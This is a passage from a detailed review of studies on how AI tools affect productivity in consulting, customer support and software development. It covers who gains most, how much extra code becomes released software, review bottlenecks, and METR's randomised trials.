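GPT-4 also made mistakes harder to spot. Graders who did not know the right answer rated recommendations written with AI 18% to 25% higher for coherence and persuasiveness, and the AI groups scored higher on both right and wrong answers. Software developers can check their work more easily, because they can find some errors by compiling the program and running its tests. But no study here varied how easy the work was to check while keeping the task the same, so it remains a plausible conjecture that ease of checking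 affects the gain.

The experiment shows that a model can fail at a task that looks ordinary to experts. It can't show how common such tasks are, because the researchers used only one and chose it for that purpose. It also tested a 2023 model, and current models might solve the same case easily. The consultants relied on the model too much even though they were working in their own field, and this behaviour may be more lasting. Training seems to have made the overreliance worse, although the difference between the two AI groups is significant only at the 10% level.

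AI may also help less when the work depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. This idea fits the difficulty with physical coordination, and it could explain why experienced open-source developers took longer with AI on their own projects. The consulting case doesn't support it, because the necessary facts were written in the interview notes and GPT-4 failed to combine them with the figures. None of these studies varied the amount of unwritten context, so this too is a conjecture.

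Whether a study measures speed or quality can change its result more than the task does. Dell'Acqua and colleagues had several sets of graders score the same 18-step shoe projects. Business students gave the AI groups grades 30% to 34% higher than the control group's, and shoe-design specialists gave them grades 36% to 39% higher. When GPT-4 graded, the gain was 17% to 19%. This gain was smaller partly because GPT-4 gave the control group 7.1 out of 10, against 4.4 from the students, so a similar rise in points became a smaller percentage. When the design specialists scored only the creativity of the ideas in the opening question, the gain was 12% to 14%.

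The evidence conflicts on how much AI helps when the work involves learning something new. According to *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), developers in a randomised trial who learned a new programming library with AI were not significantly faster than those without it, and scored 17% lower on a later test of understanding. In Anand and Idan's *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), participants who taught themselves a technical subject with an AI model did better on average than those who used traditional resources. The outcomes differ because the first study tested understanding afterwards and the second tested performance on a task. The test of understanding matters more to a company that wants its new staff to need less help next year.

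### Who takes up the tool and who gains from it

Of the three Copilot trials, only Microsoft's has data on developers' hire dates and job levels. Cui and colleagues split Microsoft's developers at the median tenure, which was between two and four years. Using Copilot raised output by 27% to 39% for developers with shorter tenure and by 8% to 13% for the others, depending on whether output was measured in pull requests, commits or builds.

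The table shows the results for pull requests, in per cent, for this split and two others.

| Split | Effect of use | p-value of the difference | Effect of the offer | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short or long tenure | 39 and 13 | 0.21 | 15 and −5 | below 0.01 |
| Junior or senior level | 40 and 7 | 0.13 | 13 and −8 | below 0.01 |
| Low or high output before the trial | 33 and 24 | 0.65 | 11 and −3 | 0.01 |

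None of the differences in the effect of use is statistically significant. A p-value of 0.21 for a gap of 26 points implies a standard error of about 21 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −15 to 67. Newer developers could have gained much more than their colleagues, or somewhat less. The pattern is the same for commits and builds, but all three measures come from the same people in the same weeks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate studies would be.

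The differences in the effect of the offer look far more conclusive, but that effect depends on how many people use the tool as well as how much it helps them. Suppose Copilot raises output by 25% for everyone who uses it. If 60% of new hires and 40% of longer-serving developers take up the offer, it raises output by 15% among new hires and 10% among the others. The gap arises only because new hires are more likely to use the tool, but it could be misread as evidence that they benefit more from it.

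At Microsoft, 81.6% of short-tenure developers had tried Copilot by the end of the data period, compared with 72.1% of long-tenure developers. Cui and colleagues warn that the differences in the effect of offering Copilot could come from differences in take-up, in benefit, or in both.

But take-up can't be the whole explanation, because if Copilot helps long-tenure developers at all, offering it to them can't lower their output, however few accept. An offer effect of −5% means the tool harmed them, the estimate is noisy, or something else is wrong with the comparison. The estimates for this group are unstable, since the effect of use is +13% when weeks with a large gap in use get extra weight and −18% when they don't.

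The comparison group may be a problem. Cui and colleagues explain the very small p-values for the unweighted estimates by a correlation of more than 0.9 between the estimates for new hires and long-serving developers. If the regression had compared developers only with others in their own tenure group, the two estimates would come from different people and would hardly be correlated, so the groups seem to share a comparison. New hires who were speeding up anyway as they settled in would then appear to benefit from Copilot, and longer-serving developers who were moving into management would appear to be harmed by it. The regression's controls for each developer don't remove trends like these.

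Anyone who had ever tried Copilot counts as a user, but short-tenure developers were more likely to keep using it after the first month. They also accepted slightly more of its suggestions (25.4% against 24.3%, a difference that could be due to chance). The smaller estimated effect of use for long-tenure developers is therefore partly due to including a larger share of people who had stopped, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge. Junior and senior developers were about equally likely to keep using Copilot, yet their estimated gains differ by as much as those of short- and long-tenure developers.

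### Novices, weak performers and regression to the mean

The clearest evidence that novices gain more comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that novice and lower-skilled agents resolved roughly 30% to 34% more issues an hour with an AI assistant, while the most experienced agents gained little speed and lost a little quality. Newer agents also became less likely to quit, which output per hour does not measure. The researchers think the assistant passed on the best agents' habits to the others. Their evidence is consistent with that, but they did not test it by changing what the assistant learned from.

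Ni and colleagues found a starker pattern at Alibaba when they divided agents into fifths by their average customer rating in the four weeks before the trial. Offering the assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points on a five-point scale in the lowest fifth and by 0.19 and 0.08 points in the next two, but had no detectable effect in the fourth. In the top fifth, ratings fell by 0.28 points and repeat contacts rose by almost one percentage point.

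Alibaba recorded whether agents used the assistant in each chat, so the effect of using it can be separated from how often agents used it. Agents in the lowest fifth used it in 39.3% of chats, and those in the top fifth in 18.3%. Using it in every chat would raise ratings by an estimated 2.14 points in the lowest fifth and lower them by 1.51 points in the top fifth. Multiplying these estimates by the rates of use gives +0.84 and −0.28, close to the effects of offering agents the assistant. Differences in take-up alone can't explain this pattern, because the effects have opposite signs.

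These numbers are still probably too large. People who score very badly or very well on a noisy measure tend to score closer to average next time, with or without AI (regression to the mean). Agents received only about 65 ratings each over the eight weeks of data, so some of those in the lowest fifth had simply been unlucky.

In a randomised trial, comparing treated agents with control agents from the same fifth removes the bias from regression to the mean. The published figures raise doubt about whether this was done. Ratings of treated agents in the lowest fifth rose by 0.80 points, from 2.18 to 2.98, almost the same as the estimated effect of 0.81. With a same-fifth comparison, that would mean control agents in the lowest fifth hardly improved, even though some were there through bad luck. More likely, the regression model compared each fifth with the whole control group, so regression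 to the mean inflates both the gain at the bottom and the loss at the top.

Ni and colleagues' preferred explanation for why the assistant might harm the best agents is that it led them to switch more between chats. Top agents who used it spent 27% longer away from a given chat (significant only at the 10% level) and took 9% longer to reply, and more of their customers returned within ten minutes. Ni and colleagues also tested rival explanations. They found that top agents did not receive a noticeably different mix of problems, that the AI's diagnoses matched theirs as often as other agents', and that top agents relied on the AI less than others did. These findings make the switching explanation more credible, but nobody randomised how often agents switched, and regression to the mean could affect these measures too.

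In the consulting experiment, consultants in the bottom half on the initial task improved by 43% with GPT-4, and those in the top half by 17%. These figures compare each person's first task, done without AI, with later tasks done with it, and leave out the control group. The first score was also a poor guide to lasting ability, since a consultant who scored one point higher on it scored only about 0.17 points higher on the later tasks. Regression to the mean could therefore explain much of the difference between 43% and 17%. Comparing treated and control consultants within each half would show how much.

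Grouping people by education avoids this problem, because whether someone has a degree doesn't depend on luck that day. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 in Argentina. The task took about 20 minutes and began with an email from an imaginary boss. Participants had to read several documents, work out what was going wrong in the business and write a reply that proposed a solution. The researchers randomly gave some of them an assistant based on GPT-4.1. They defined the better-educated group in advance as people who had completed more than half of a degree or other course after high school.

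Without AI, the better-educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less-educated group. AI raised the better-educated group's scores by 0.834 and the less-educated group's by 1.242, so the gap fell to about 0.14, roughly a quarter of its original size. This is a cleaner result than those from Microsoft or Alibaba, but it measures the quality of one short piece of work done online without knowledge of a particular company. It can't show what happens to output in a job.

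Cruces and colleagues then took the assistant away and asked participants to explain the cause of the business's problem. People who had used AI did no worse than the others, and the less-educated ones did slightly better (0.171 standard deviations), so they had not merely copied its answers. The gap between the two education groups was 0.200, larger than it had been with AI. Participants did much better on this follow-up only if they had combined heavy use of AI with their own effort.

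AI may also make people's kind of expertise matter less. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment on product innovation by Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, professionals who used AI produced balanced solutions whatever their background. Similarly, in the product-design study, product managers, who don't normally design, saved time on the simpler design tasks, while professional designers saved time only on the most complex one. Novices may gain most on tasks that experts already do quickly.

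### Where experienced workers gain more

Other studies find that AI helps stronger performers more. In a field experiment cited by Cruces and colleagues, Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser. It had no significant effect on average revenue or profit, but stronger businesses gained and weaker ones lost. In a university debating competition, Roldan found that AI helped high-ability students more. Advice about running a business is harder to judge than a suggested reply to a customer, and someone who can't tell good advice from bad may be better off without it.

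In a review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, novices tended to gain more on simple tasks, and the evidence on complex ones was mixed. They add that gains on simple tasks may reflect people pasting in AI output unchanged, in which case a novice's gain shows what the AI can do alone. Anand and Idan found that skill in getting useful answers from the model and checking them predicted who gained, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People who were poor at this gained little, and some did worse than without AI. This skill was not randomly assigned, so its link to the gains could reflect something else, such as effort.

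For software, the main evidence that experience helps comes from *Who is using AI to code?* by Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (*Science*, 2026). They trained a program to recognise AI-written code and ran it on more than 30 million commits to open-source Python projects. The human-written training examples date mostly from 2018, before capable AI coding tools existed. To make matching AI examples, they had one model describe each human-written function in English and another write code from the description. On new examples, the program scored 0.96 at telling human and AI code apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

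By the end of 2024, AI wrote an estimated 29% of new Python functions by American developers. Daniotti and colleagues compared each developer's commits in quarters when they used more AI with quarters when they used less. An increase in AI use from zero to the 29% average was associated with 3.6% more commits overall and 6.2% more among senior developers. There was no significant effect for early-career developers, even though the newest developers on GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the most experienced. Daniotti and colleagues suggest that senior developers are quicker to understand AI-written code and notice its mistakes, but they did not test this.

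The study measures how much AI each person used, which the company trials couldn't do well, but it did not randomly assign AI use. A developer may use more AI in a quarter when they also have more time to code, which would exaggerate the gain. Errors by the program that detects AI code have the opposite effect, because they blur the difference between heavy and light use. Daniotti and colleagues report that the estimates rise substantially after a correction for these errors. They calculate that other researchers' experiments imply a gain of 6.0% to 15.7% at the same 29% rate of use. If the program makes more errors on early-career developers' code, the study would understate their gain more than senior developers'.

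The results from Microsoft and from *Science* contradict each other less than they seem to. The Microsoft trial measured how long developers had worked at the company, and a new hire there may have programmed for 15 years. Daniotti and colleagues instead measured developers' experience, and they studied open-source work, where no manager sets the tasks. The Microsoft estimates also have such wide intervals that long-tenure developers could have gained as much as new ones. The earlier evidence from GitHub does not settle the question, because Demirer and colleagues found larger percentage gains among developers who commit rarely, and these need not be beginners.

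A manager of experienced developers therefore has little reason to assume that they will gain much more or much less than the published average. In customer support, it is much safer to expect new staff to gain the most.

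## How much of the extra code becomes finished software

The company trials counted pull requests rather than released software. If review, merging, testing and release take as long as before, a 26% rise in pull requests may lead to a much smaller rise in released software.

Pass-through is the share of a gain at an early step that reaches a later one. If commits rise by 40% and releases by 10%, the pass-through from commits to releases is 10/40, or a quarter.

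Three studies from 2026 follow AI-assisted work beyond the writing of code. Demirer and colleagues tracked public projects on GitHub as far as releases and app stores. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) tracked work inside 718 companies until teams marked it as done. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied one company whose management set a target of doubling output. None of the studies assigned AI tools at random.

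### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues measured how much each developer's weekly output had changed 21 to 30 weeks after they adopted a tool, and subtracted the change for a matched developer a year earlier. The table shows the percentage rise at each stage.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228 | 741 | 658 | 1,628 |
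| Files changed | 51 | 187 | 52 | 290 |
| Commits | 36 | 109 | 34 | 179 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 65 | 72 | 148 |
| Projects worked on | 14 | 26 | 14 | 53 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 | none | 30 |

Most people who adopt an autonomous agent also use an interactive one, so the researchers count work in pull requests that an agent opened towards autonomous agents and the rest of these users' work towards interactive agents. Autonomous agents can't publish releases by themselves, so they have no figure in the last row.

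The study's best-known numbers add together the effects of the different tools. Commits rise by about 40% with autocomplete, 140% with interactive agents as well, and 180% with all three tools, while projects rise by 50% and releases by 30%. The percentage increase in releases is therefore about a sixth of the increase in commits.

The researchers did not follow any one group of developers through all three steps. The autocomplete figures come from people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022 and the agent figures from people who adopted agents in 2025, each compared with their own earlier output. If many of the second group already used autocomplete, the gains would multiply rather than add, and commits would rise by about 230% (1.36 × 2.43 = 3.30). Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article, reports that a later version of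 the study covers more than 500,000 developers and puts the gains at 240% for commits, much higher than before, 80% for projects, and 30% for releases, the same as before.

The average for interactive agents also combines very different results for different products. Releases rose by 29% among people who adopted Claude Code, 1% among those who adopted GitHub's interactive agent, and not at all among those who adopted Codex, with standard errors between 4 and 8 points. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that Claude Code's early users may have been more skilled, which could explain the difference.

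### How far to trust the GitHub estimates

The placebo tests, on coding tools without AI, show how much of the gain could come from people adopting tools when they are busy. Activity jumped at adoption and fell back within about five weeks. Buying GitHub Pro, a paid plan without AI features, had no lasting effect, while adopting Docker, a tool for packaging programs, left commits about 23% higher. Because Docker itself may help developers, Demirer and colleagues treat 23% as the most that busy periods could contribute. That is small compared with the 109% gain for interactive agents. An effect of that size would matter much more for releases, where the estimated gain is only 10% or 20%, although the researchers report that the placebo effects are much smaller than the AI effects at every stage.

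The company trials offer another check on the autocomplete estimates. The 36% rise in commits is within Microsoft's wide interval but slightly above the top of the pooled interval, which is about 33%. The 11% rise in pull requests is within the pooled interval. In the trials, the estimated gain was larger for pull requests (26%) than for commits (14%), but the errors are too large to rule out a gain that shrinks between commits and pull requests.

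The rows of the table also describe different people. The estimate for releases leaves out developers who had released nothing before adoption, so it covers only 3,522 of the 14,026 autocomplete adopters in the estimate for commits. These developers are probably more active than the rest, and more active developers gained less in percentage terms. Among interactive-agent users, commits rose by 217% in the least active quarter and by 62% in the most active. Some of the drop in the gain between commits and releases could therefore come from the change in people. But the gain still shrank towards releases when the researchers estimated the effects separately for ten groups with different levels of earlier output, so the change in people is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

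But the same rule also removes anyone who published software for the first time because AI made it possible. If there are many such people, the 30% is too low.

The data also cover only public projects. According to GitHub's internal records for November 2025, 24.2% of the people who used its autonomous agent could be identified from public traces, and those people did 72.9% of their agent work in public. Demirer and colleagues state that the study doesn't cover enterprise software or software that companies write for their own use, which is what many employed developers work on.

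### New apps and their users

Demirer and colleagues counted the new programs that appeared each month in four online stores. Apple's App Store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000 in 2026. New apps on Google Play fell from more than 120,000 a month in 2020 to about 42,000 in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. The number of new programs on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, did not accelerate.

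The researchers measured use by adding up the downloads each month's new apps received in their first three months. For Apple, which doesn't publish downloads, they used the number of ratings. Total use stayed roughly flat for Apple and Google and continued an earlier decline for Chrome. A larger share of new apps also had almost no users. The share of iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

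The researchers conclude from this that the additional apps brought users little benefit. They found no sign of new hits, of many small apps that together had a large audience, or of niche apps that suited people better than the old ones. The conclusion about niche apps seems too strong. Suppose a store goes from 100 new apps a month, of which 21 find a small audience, to 200, of which 28 do. The share with an audience falls from 21% to 14%, as it did on the iPhone, but the number with an audience rises by a third. Total use could stay flat while some people switch to an app they prefer.

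The flat totals make it unlikely that a large amount of potentially popular software had gone unwritten. They don't show whether the additional apps are poor, or whether they are as good as the old ones and people have no time to find them. Demirer and colleagues leave both possibilities open, and note that agents had been available for barely a year when their data ended.

### A model of the shrinking gain

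To explain why the gain shrinks, Demirer and colleagues built a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with new human effort. A finished pull request, for example, needs both commits and someone's time to put them together and check them. AI can increase the number of commits without giving people more time for that work.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. At zero the inputs combine in fixed proportions, as wheels and car bodies do, and additional wheels are useless without more bodies. At higher values, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. If AI multiplies the previous stage's output by A and human effort stays the same, the current stage's output is multiplied by

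G = [w × A^ρ + (1 − w)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here w is the weight on the previous stage's output, and for small changes, a 1% rise in that output raises the current stage's output by w%. The researchers estimate that σ is about 0.25, which makes ρ about −3. The formula then takes a weighted average of the inverse cubes of the two inputs (1 divided by each input cubed). An abundant input has a tiny inverse cube, so the scarce input largely determines the result.

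If the two inputs have equal weights and AI doubles the amount of code, the next stage produces 21% more. The inverse cube of 2 is 0.125, and the inverse cube of human effort, which hasn't changed, is 1. Their average is 0.5625, and 1 divided by the cube root of 0.5625 is 1.21. For the following stage, averaging 0.5625 with 1 gives 0.78, so output rises by 9%. The gain at the stage after that is 4%.

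If AI wrote an unlimited amount of code, its inverse cube would be zero and the average would be 0.5. Output at the next stage would rise by 26%, the largest gain possible from more code if human effort stays the same. This limit depends heavily on the elasticity. With equal weights, it is 100% if σ is 0.5 and 700% if σ is 0.75, and there is no limit if σ is 1 or more.

Equal weights are only an illustration. Demirer and colleagues found that a weight of 0.75 and an elasticity of 0.25 best fit the autocomplete results. They fitted the model to autocomplete because it helps only with writing code, so any gain at a later stage must have passed through the earlier ones. They then estimated what interactive agents would achieve if they also helped only with writing code. The next table applies the formula, with these values, to the measured rise in lines of code and compares the results with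 the measured gains in per cent.

| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, model | Interactive agents, measured | Interactive agents, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 51 | 54 | 187 | 58 |
| Commits | 36 | 30 | 109 | 32 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 19 | 65 | 20 |
| Projects worked on | 14 | 13 | 26 | 13 |
| Releases | 10 | 9 | 20 | 9 |

The model fits the autocomplete results well, except at pull requests. For interactive agents, the measured gains are two to three times as large as the model allows. In the model, even unlimited code raises releases by only 9% after passing through five stages, and autocomplete had already produced nearly all of that gain. The rest of the 20% must therefore come from help at later stages. This is plausible because an interactive agent also runs tests, edits several files at once and summarises changes for the reviewer.

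The model is much simpler than real software work, and Demirer and colleagues call the result suggestive. They fit two numbers to five points from one tool, and assume that both numbers are the same at every stage. The model's starting point, a 228% rise in lines of code, is also doubtful. If AI writes longer code for the same job, part of that rise was never a gain, and its disappearance at later stages would look like a bottleneck in the model. The researchers reply that longer code can't affect commits, pull requests or releases, and that the number of lines per commit did not fall, so developers weren't inflating their commit counts by splitting up their work. This reply supports the pattern in the table more than the estimate of 0.25, which depends on the count of lines.

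The assumption that matters most to a company is that human effort at the later stages stays fixed. But developers who spend less time typing can spend more time reviewing. In the example with equal weights, if they put 20% more effort into the next stage while AI doubles the code, that stage's output rises by 42% instead of 21%. If the model is roughly right, a company can gain as much from moving people's time to the slow step as from the tool.

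### Inside 718 companies

Chen and Stratton studied the commercial software that the GitHub data leave out. Their data come from Jellyfish, a firm whose product helps companies track their engineering teams' work. The August 2026 version of their study covers about 300 million events between January 2021 and March 2026, including commits, pull requests, meetings and tasks in Jira, a program teams use to list work and mark it as resolved.

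The companies adopted AI tools at different times, and Chen and Stratton compared early adopters with companies that adopted later or not at all. They argue that the adoption date depends largely on how long a company spends on security checks, legal approval and small trials, which has little to do with how its output would have grown anyway. This is plausible, but a company with slow approvals may also be slow to change in other ways.

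Coding assistants, which predate agents, raised lines of code by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the rise in commits was statistically distinguishable from zero. Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. These figures measure the effect of a company adopting the tool, whether or not each developer used it, so they are lower than the GitHub figures for individual adopters.

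To measure finished work, Chen and Stratton counted resolved Jira issues, which teams close once the code is live, and resolved epics, which are whole features or projects. Both rose slightly after companies adopted agents, but the increases were not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the researchers could rule out a rise of more than 12%.

Some of the gain in pull requests may still have carried over to finished issues. If a third of the 23% rise had done so, finished issues would have risen by about 8%, well within the range the data allow. The August figures are compatible with any share from zero to about half (12/23) carrying over.

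In *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026), Woodruff summarises a later version of the study, dated 14 November, which covers 655 companies and runs to August 2026. Lines of code rose by 44%, pull requests by 35.7% and resolved issues by 13.7%, a rise Chen and Stratton call borderline. The new estimate for issues is higher than the maximum in the August version, but the two results don't necessarily conflict, because the additional months include newer agents and more experience with them. The percentage increase in resolved issues was about 38% as large as the increase in pull requests (13.7/35.7), with a wide margin of error.

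In the August version, Chen and Stratton found no significant effect of agents on how many people companies employ, and ruled out a fall of more than 2.9%. For engineers the estimate is less precise, and a fall of up to 13.8% is still possible.

### The evidence on code review

Chen and Stratton trace the gap to code review. In the August version of their paper, according to Pipeline Mag, average review time rose by 49% after companies adopted agents, and comments per pull request rose by 35%. The share of pull requests with requested changes nearly doubled, rising 12 percentage points from 13%. In the November version, according to Woodruff, the time from opening a pull request to its approval rose by 56.1%.

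Pull requests did not get significantly bigger in the August version, so longer changes don't explain the delay. Either the code needed more correction or the reviewers became stricter, and there is some evidence for the second. One junior engineer told the researchers that the company began to require senior approval for AI-generated code after such code caused outages. The engineer also said that on one project a single senior engineer, who could look at changes about once a week, had to approve all of them. A rule like that lengthens review even if the average quality of the code hasn't changed.

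Companies tried to speed up review. The share of workers who reviewed code rose by 14%, and nearly 80% of the companies had used an AI review tool by March 2026, but those tools commented on only 10.8% of pull requests. In the November data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews, so companies may not be able to add reviewers quickly by hiring or by moving people from other teams.

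Woodruff also reports Chen and Stratton's estimate that companies put 43.4% more labour into reviewing and 22.7% less into coding. Because there are 35.7% more pull requests to review, review labour per pull request rises only about 6% (1.434/1.357). If these estimates are right, much of the 56% delay is time that pull requests spend waiting for a reviewer, and reorganising the queue could help even if reviewers don't read any faster.

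### One company that doubled its pull requests

He and colleagues studied a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

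The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. All developers shared part of that rise, whether or not they used AI. He and colleagues compared each developer with coworkers in the same month and estimate that adopting and continuing to use AI multiplied a developer's pull requests by about 1.46. The effect on the company's output could be anywhere from 1.46 to 2.09 times, depending on how much of the shared rise also came from AI.

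Two other estimates, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted, are much lower. The gains are about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. The researchers reasonably argue that this method understates an effect that grows with use, but 1.46 is still one estimate from a wide range.

A public target gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces, but the researchers found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and very small ones became less common. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The gain was similar across levels of seniority, between 27% and 42%. It varied more with the age of the code, from 44% in projects the company had started since 2022 to 12% in older ones, though the estimate for older projects is uncertain.

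Reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests at the end than at the start, which is mildly reassuring. But reverts per developer still rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Bug fixes grew to 2.6 times their earlier level and new features to 2.1 times. The researchers had no access to the company's issue tracker, so they can't tell whether the additional fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced.

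Reviewers at this company came under the same pressure as those elsewhere. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level but the number of reviewers only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. After the target was in place, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same author.

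The company coped mainly by reviewing less by hand. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%. A company can evidently get past the review bottleneck if it accepts less human checking. The revert figures show no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but they would not capture slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain.

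This result fits the other studies better than it seems to. The 46% gain in pull requests is between the 36% in the later version of Chen and Stratton's study and the 65% that Demirer and colleagues found for interactive agents. He and colleagues tracked changes only until they were merged, so their data can't show whether customers got twice as many features. They also consider the company close to a best case, because it had unlimited tool budgets, many new projects and strong pressure from senior management. Tool spending per pull request rose more than tenfold between July 2025 and April 2026.

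### Why the gain shrinks, and whether it will keep shrinking

If people remain a bottleneck, code output will keep growing and review queues will stay long, but a smaller share of the gain in code will reach finished software with each generation of tools. The GitHub data fit this fairly well, since 28% of the gain in commits reached releases with autocomplete and 19% with interactive agents. Woodruff reports that Chen and Stratton project software output to rise by 57.8% by 2031 and then level off if review continues at its present pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding. The long-run gain therefore depends heavily on whether AI can take over review, which He and colleagues saw one company attempt within a year.

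The gap could also be a delay while companies reorganise. Computers brought little measurable gain in the 1970s and 1980s until companies changed how they worked, a comparison He and colleagues also draw. If this explains the gap, the share of extra code that becomes finished software should rise with time since adoption, even if the tools stay the same. Releases on GitHub did build up gradually after people adopted agents, while commits jumped, and the rise in resolved issues was larger in the November version of Chen and Stratton's study than in the August version. But code output rose between those versions too, so the share that became finished software may not have changed.

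The effect of time is hard to separate from the effect of better models. Among people who adopted Claude Code in its first weeks, the gain in commits held steady for months, then rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. Early autocomplete users, whose tool did not change, showed no such growth, so Demirer and colleagues credit the models rather than practice. A study by He and colleagues found instead that gains grew with each developer's accumulated use, and that AI users did not pull further ahead of non-users after new models came out. Their test is weak because few developers were still working without AI by then, and because developers who produce more also accumulate more use. They also found that the average gain changed little after the first month. A simple delay is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it is weak.

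The counts may also miss part of the gain. A release with ten new features counts the same as a release with two, and a team that releases every two weeks will show no rise however much code it writes. If this explains the gap, finished items should be getting bigger or better. Jellyfish suggests that developers put the time they save into testing, more careful reviews and tidying old code, and reports that AI-assisted pull requests contain 18% more code.

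The best test so far gives little support to the idea that items have become bigger. Chen and Stratton trained a program to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and the average prediction did not change after companies adopted AI. The program can estimate the size of a task, but probably not how well it was done. Bug reports are a rough measure of quality, and in the November version they did not change significantly either. Customers could still be getting software that is faster or easier to use, which neither measure would detect.

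The remaining possible explanation is slow growth in demand. A company may want to build only so many features, and people have limited time for new apps. If so, teams should finish their planned work early, review queues should be short, and companies should eventually need fewer developers. Inside companies, however, review queues are growing and employment has hardly changed, which is evidence against this explanation. In the app stores, limited demand explains the facts better than a shortage of reviewers, because the additional apps have been published but few people use them.

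## Running an experiment when most developers already use AI

None of the studies that followed code through to finished software assigned AI tools at random. Randomized trials have become harder to run because most developers now use AI, many would refuse to stop, and a tool may be out of date before its trial ends.

### How far the tools have moved

METR, the research organisation where Becker and colleagues ran their trial of open-source developers, tracks AI progress by models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives about 4 minutes for the 2023 versions of GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025. The first versions of Copilot, which supplied much of the pooled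 evidence, ran on models older than GPT-4.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and they estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it triples during a six-month trial. If a company starts a trial in January and reads the results in December, the tested tool's successors will handle tasks ten times as long.

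These time horizons are rough estimates, and they don't convert into output. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, so the jump from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changes by less than 10% regardless of how human completion times are treated, but that the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Work that passes a test may also be unusable. In March 2026, METR reported in its *Notes*, a series of short research updates, that project maintainers would reject about half of recent agents' pull requests that had passed a standard coding benchmark. Still, the time horizons show that the pooled trials tested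 far weaker tools than today's.

### The first METR trial and the gap in perception

Becker and colleagues ran a trial in early 2025 that found tasks took 19% longer with AI. They recruited 16 developers who, on average, had worked on the same project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The developers earned $150 an hour and supplied 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. The researchers randomly assigned 136 tasks to allow AI and 110 to prohibit it. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

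The 95% interval for the increase in completion time is 2% to 39%. The raw averages differ by 34%, more than the adjusted estimate, because the tasks assigned to the AI condition were, by chance, slightly harder. Becker and colleagues corrected for this using developers' forecasts of how long each task would take, made before the tasks were randomly assigned.

Those forecasts also show how wrong people can be about their own speed. Before the experiment, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, an error of almost 40 percentage points. Experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning researchers 38%. The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their forecasts of each task's length and the time it took.

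It isn't clear why. Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken that for taking less time. Developers also never see the same task done both with and without AI, so they have no direct comparison to correct their impression of speed.

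The trial also shows that lines of code can be a misleading measure of productivity. When developers could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines per forecast hour of work, but the work took 19% longer. An experiment that measured only lines of code would have reported a large gain.

The study had only sixteen developers, and the setting was difficult for AI. Becker and colleagues found signs that developers lost more time on the tasks they knew best, and that AI lacked the unwritten knowledge these projects depend on. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new, small projects or to better tools.

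### The second METR trial and its missing people

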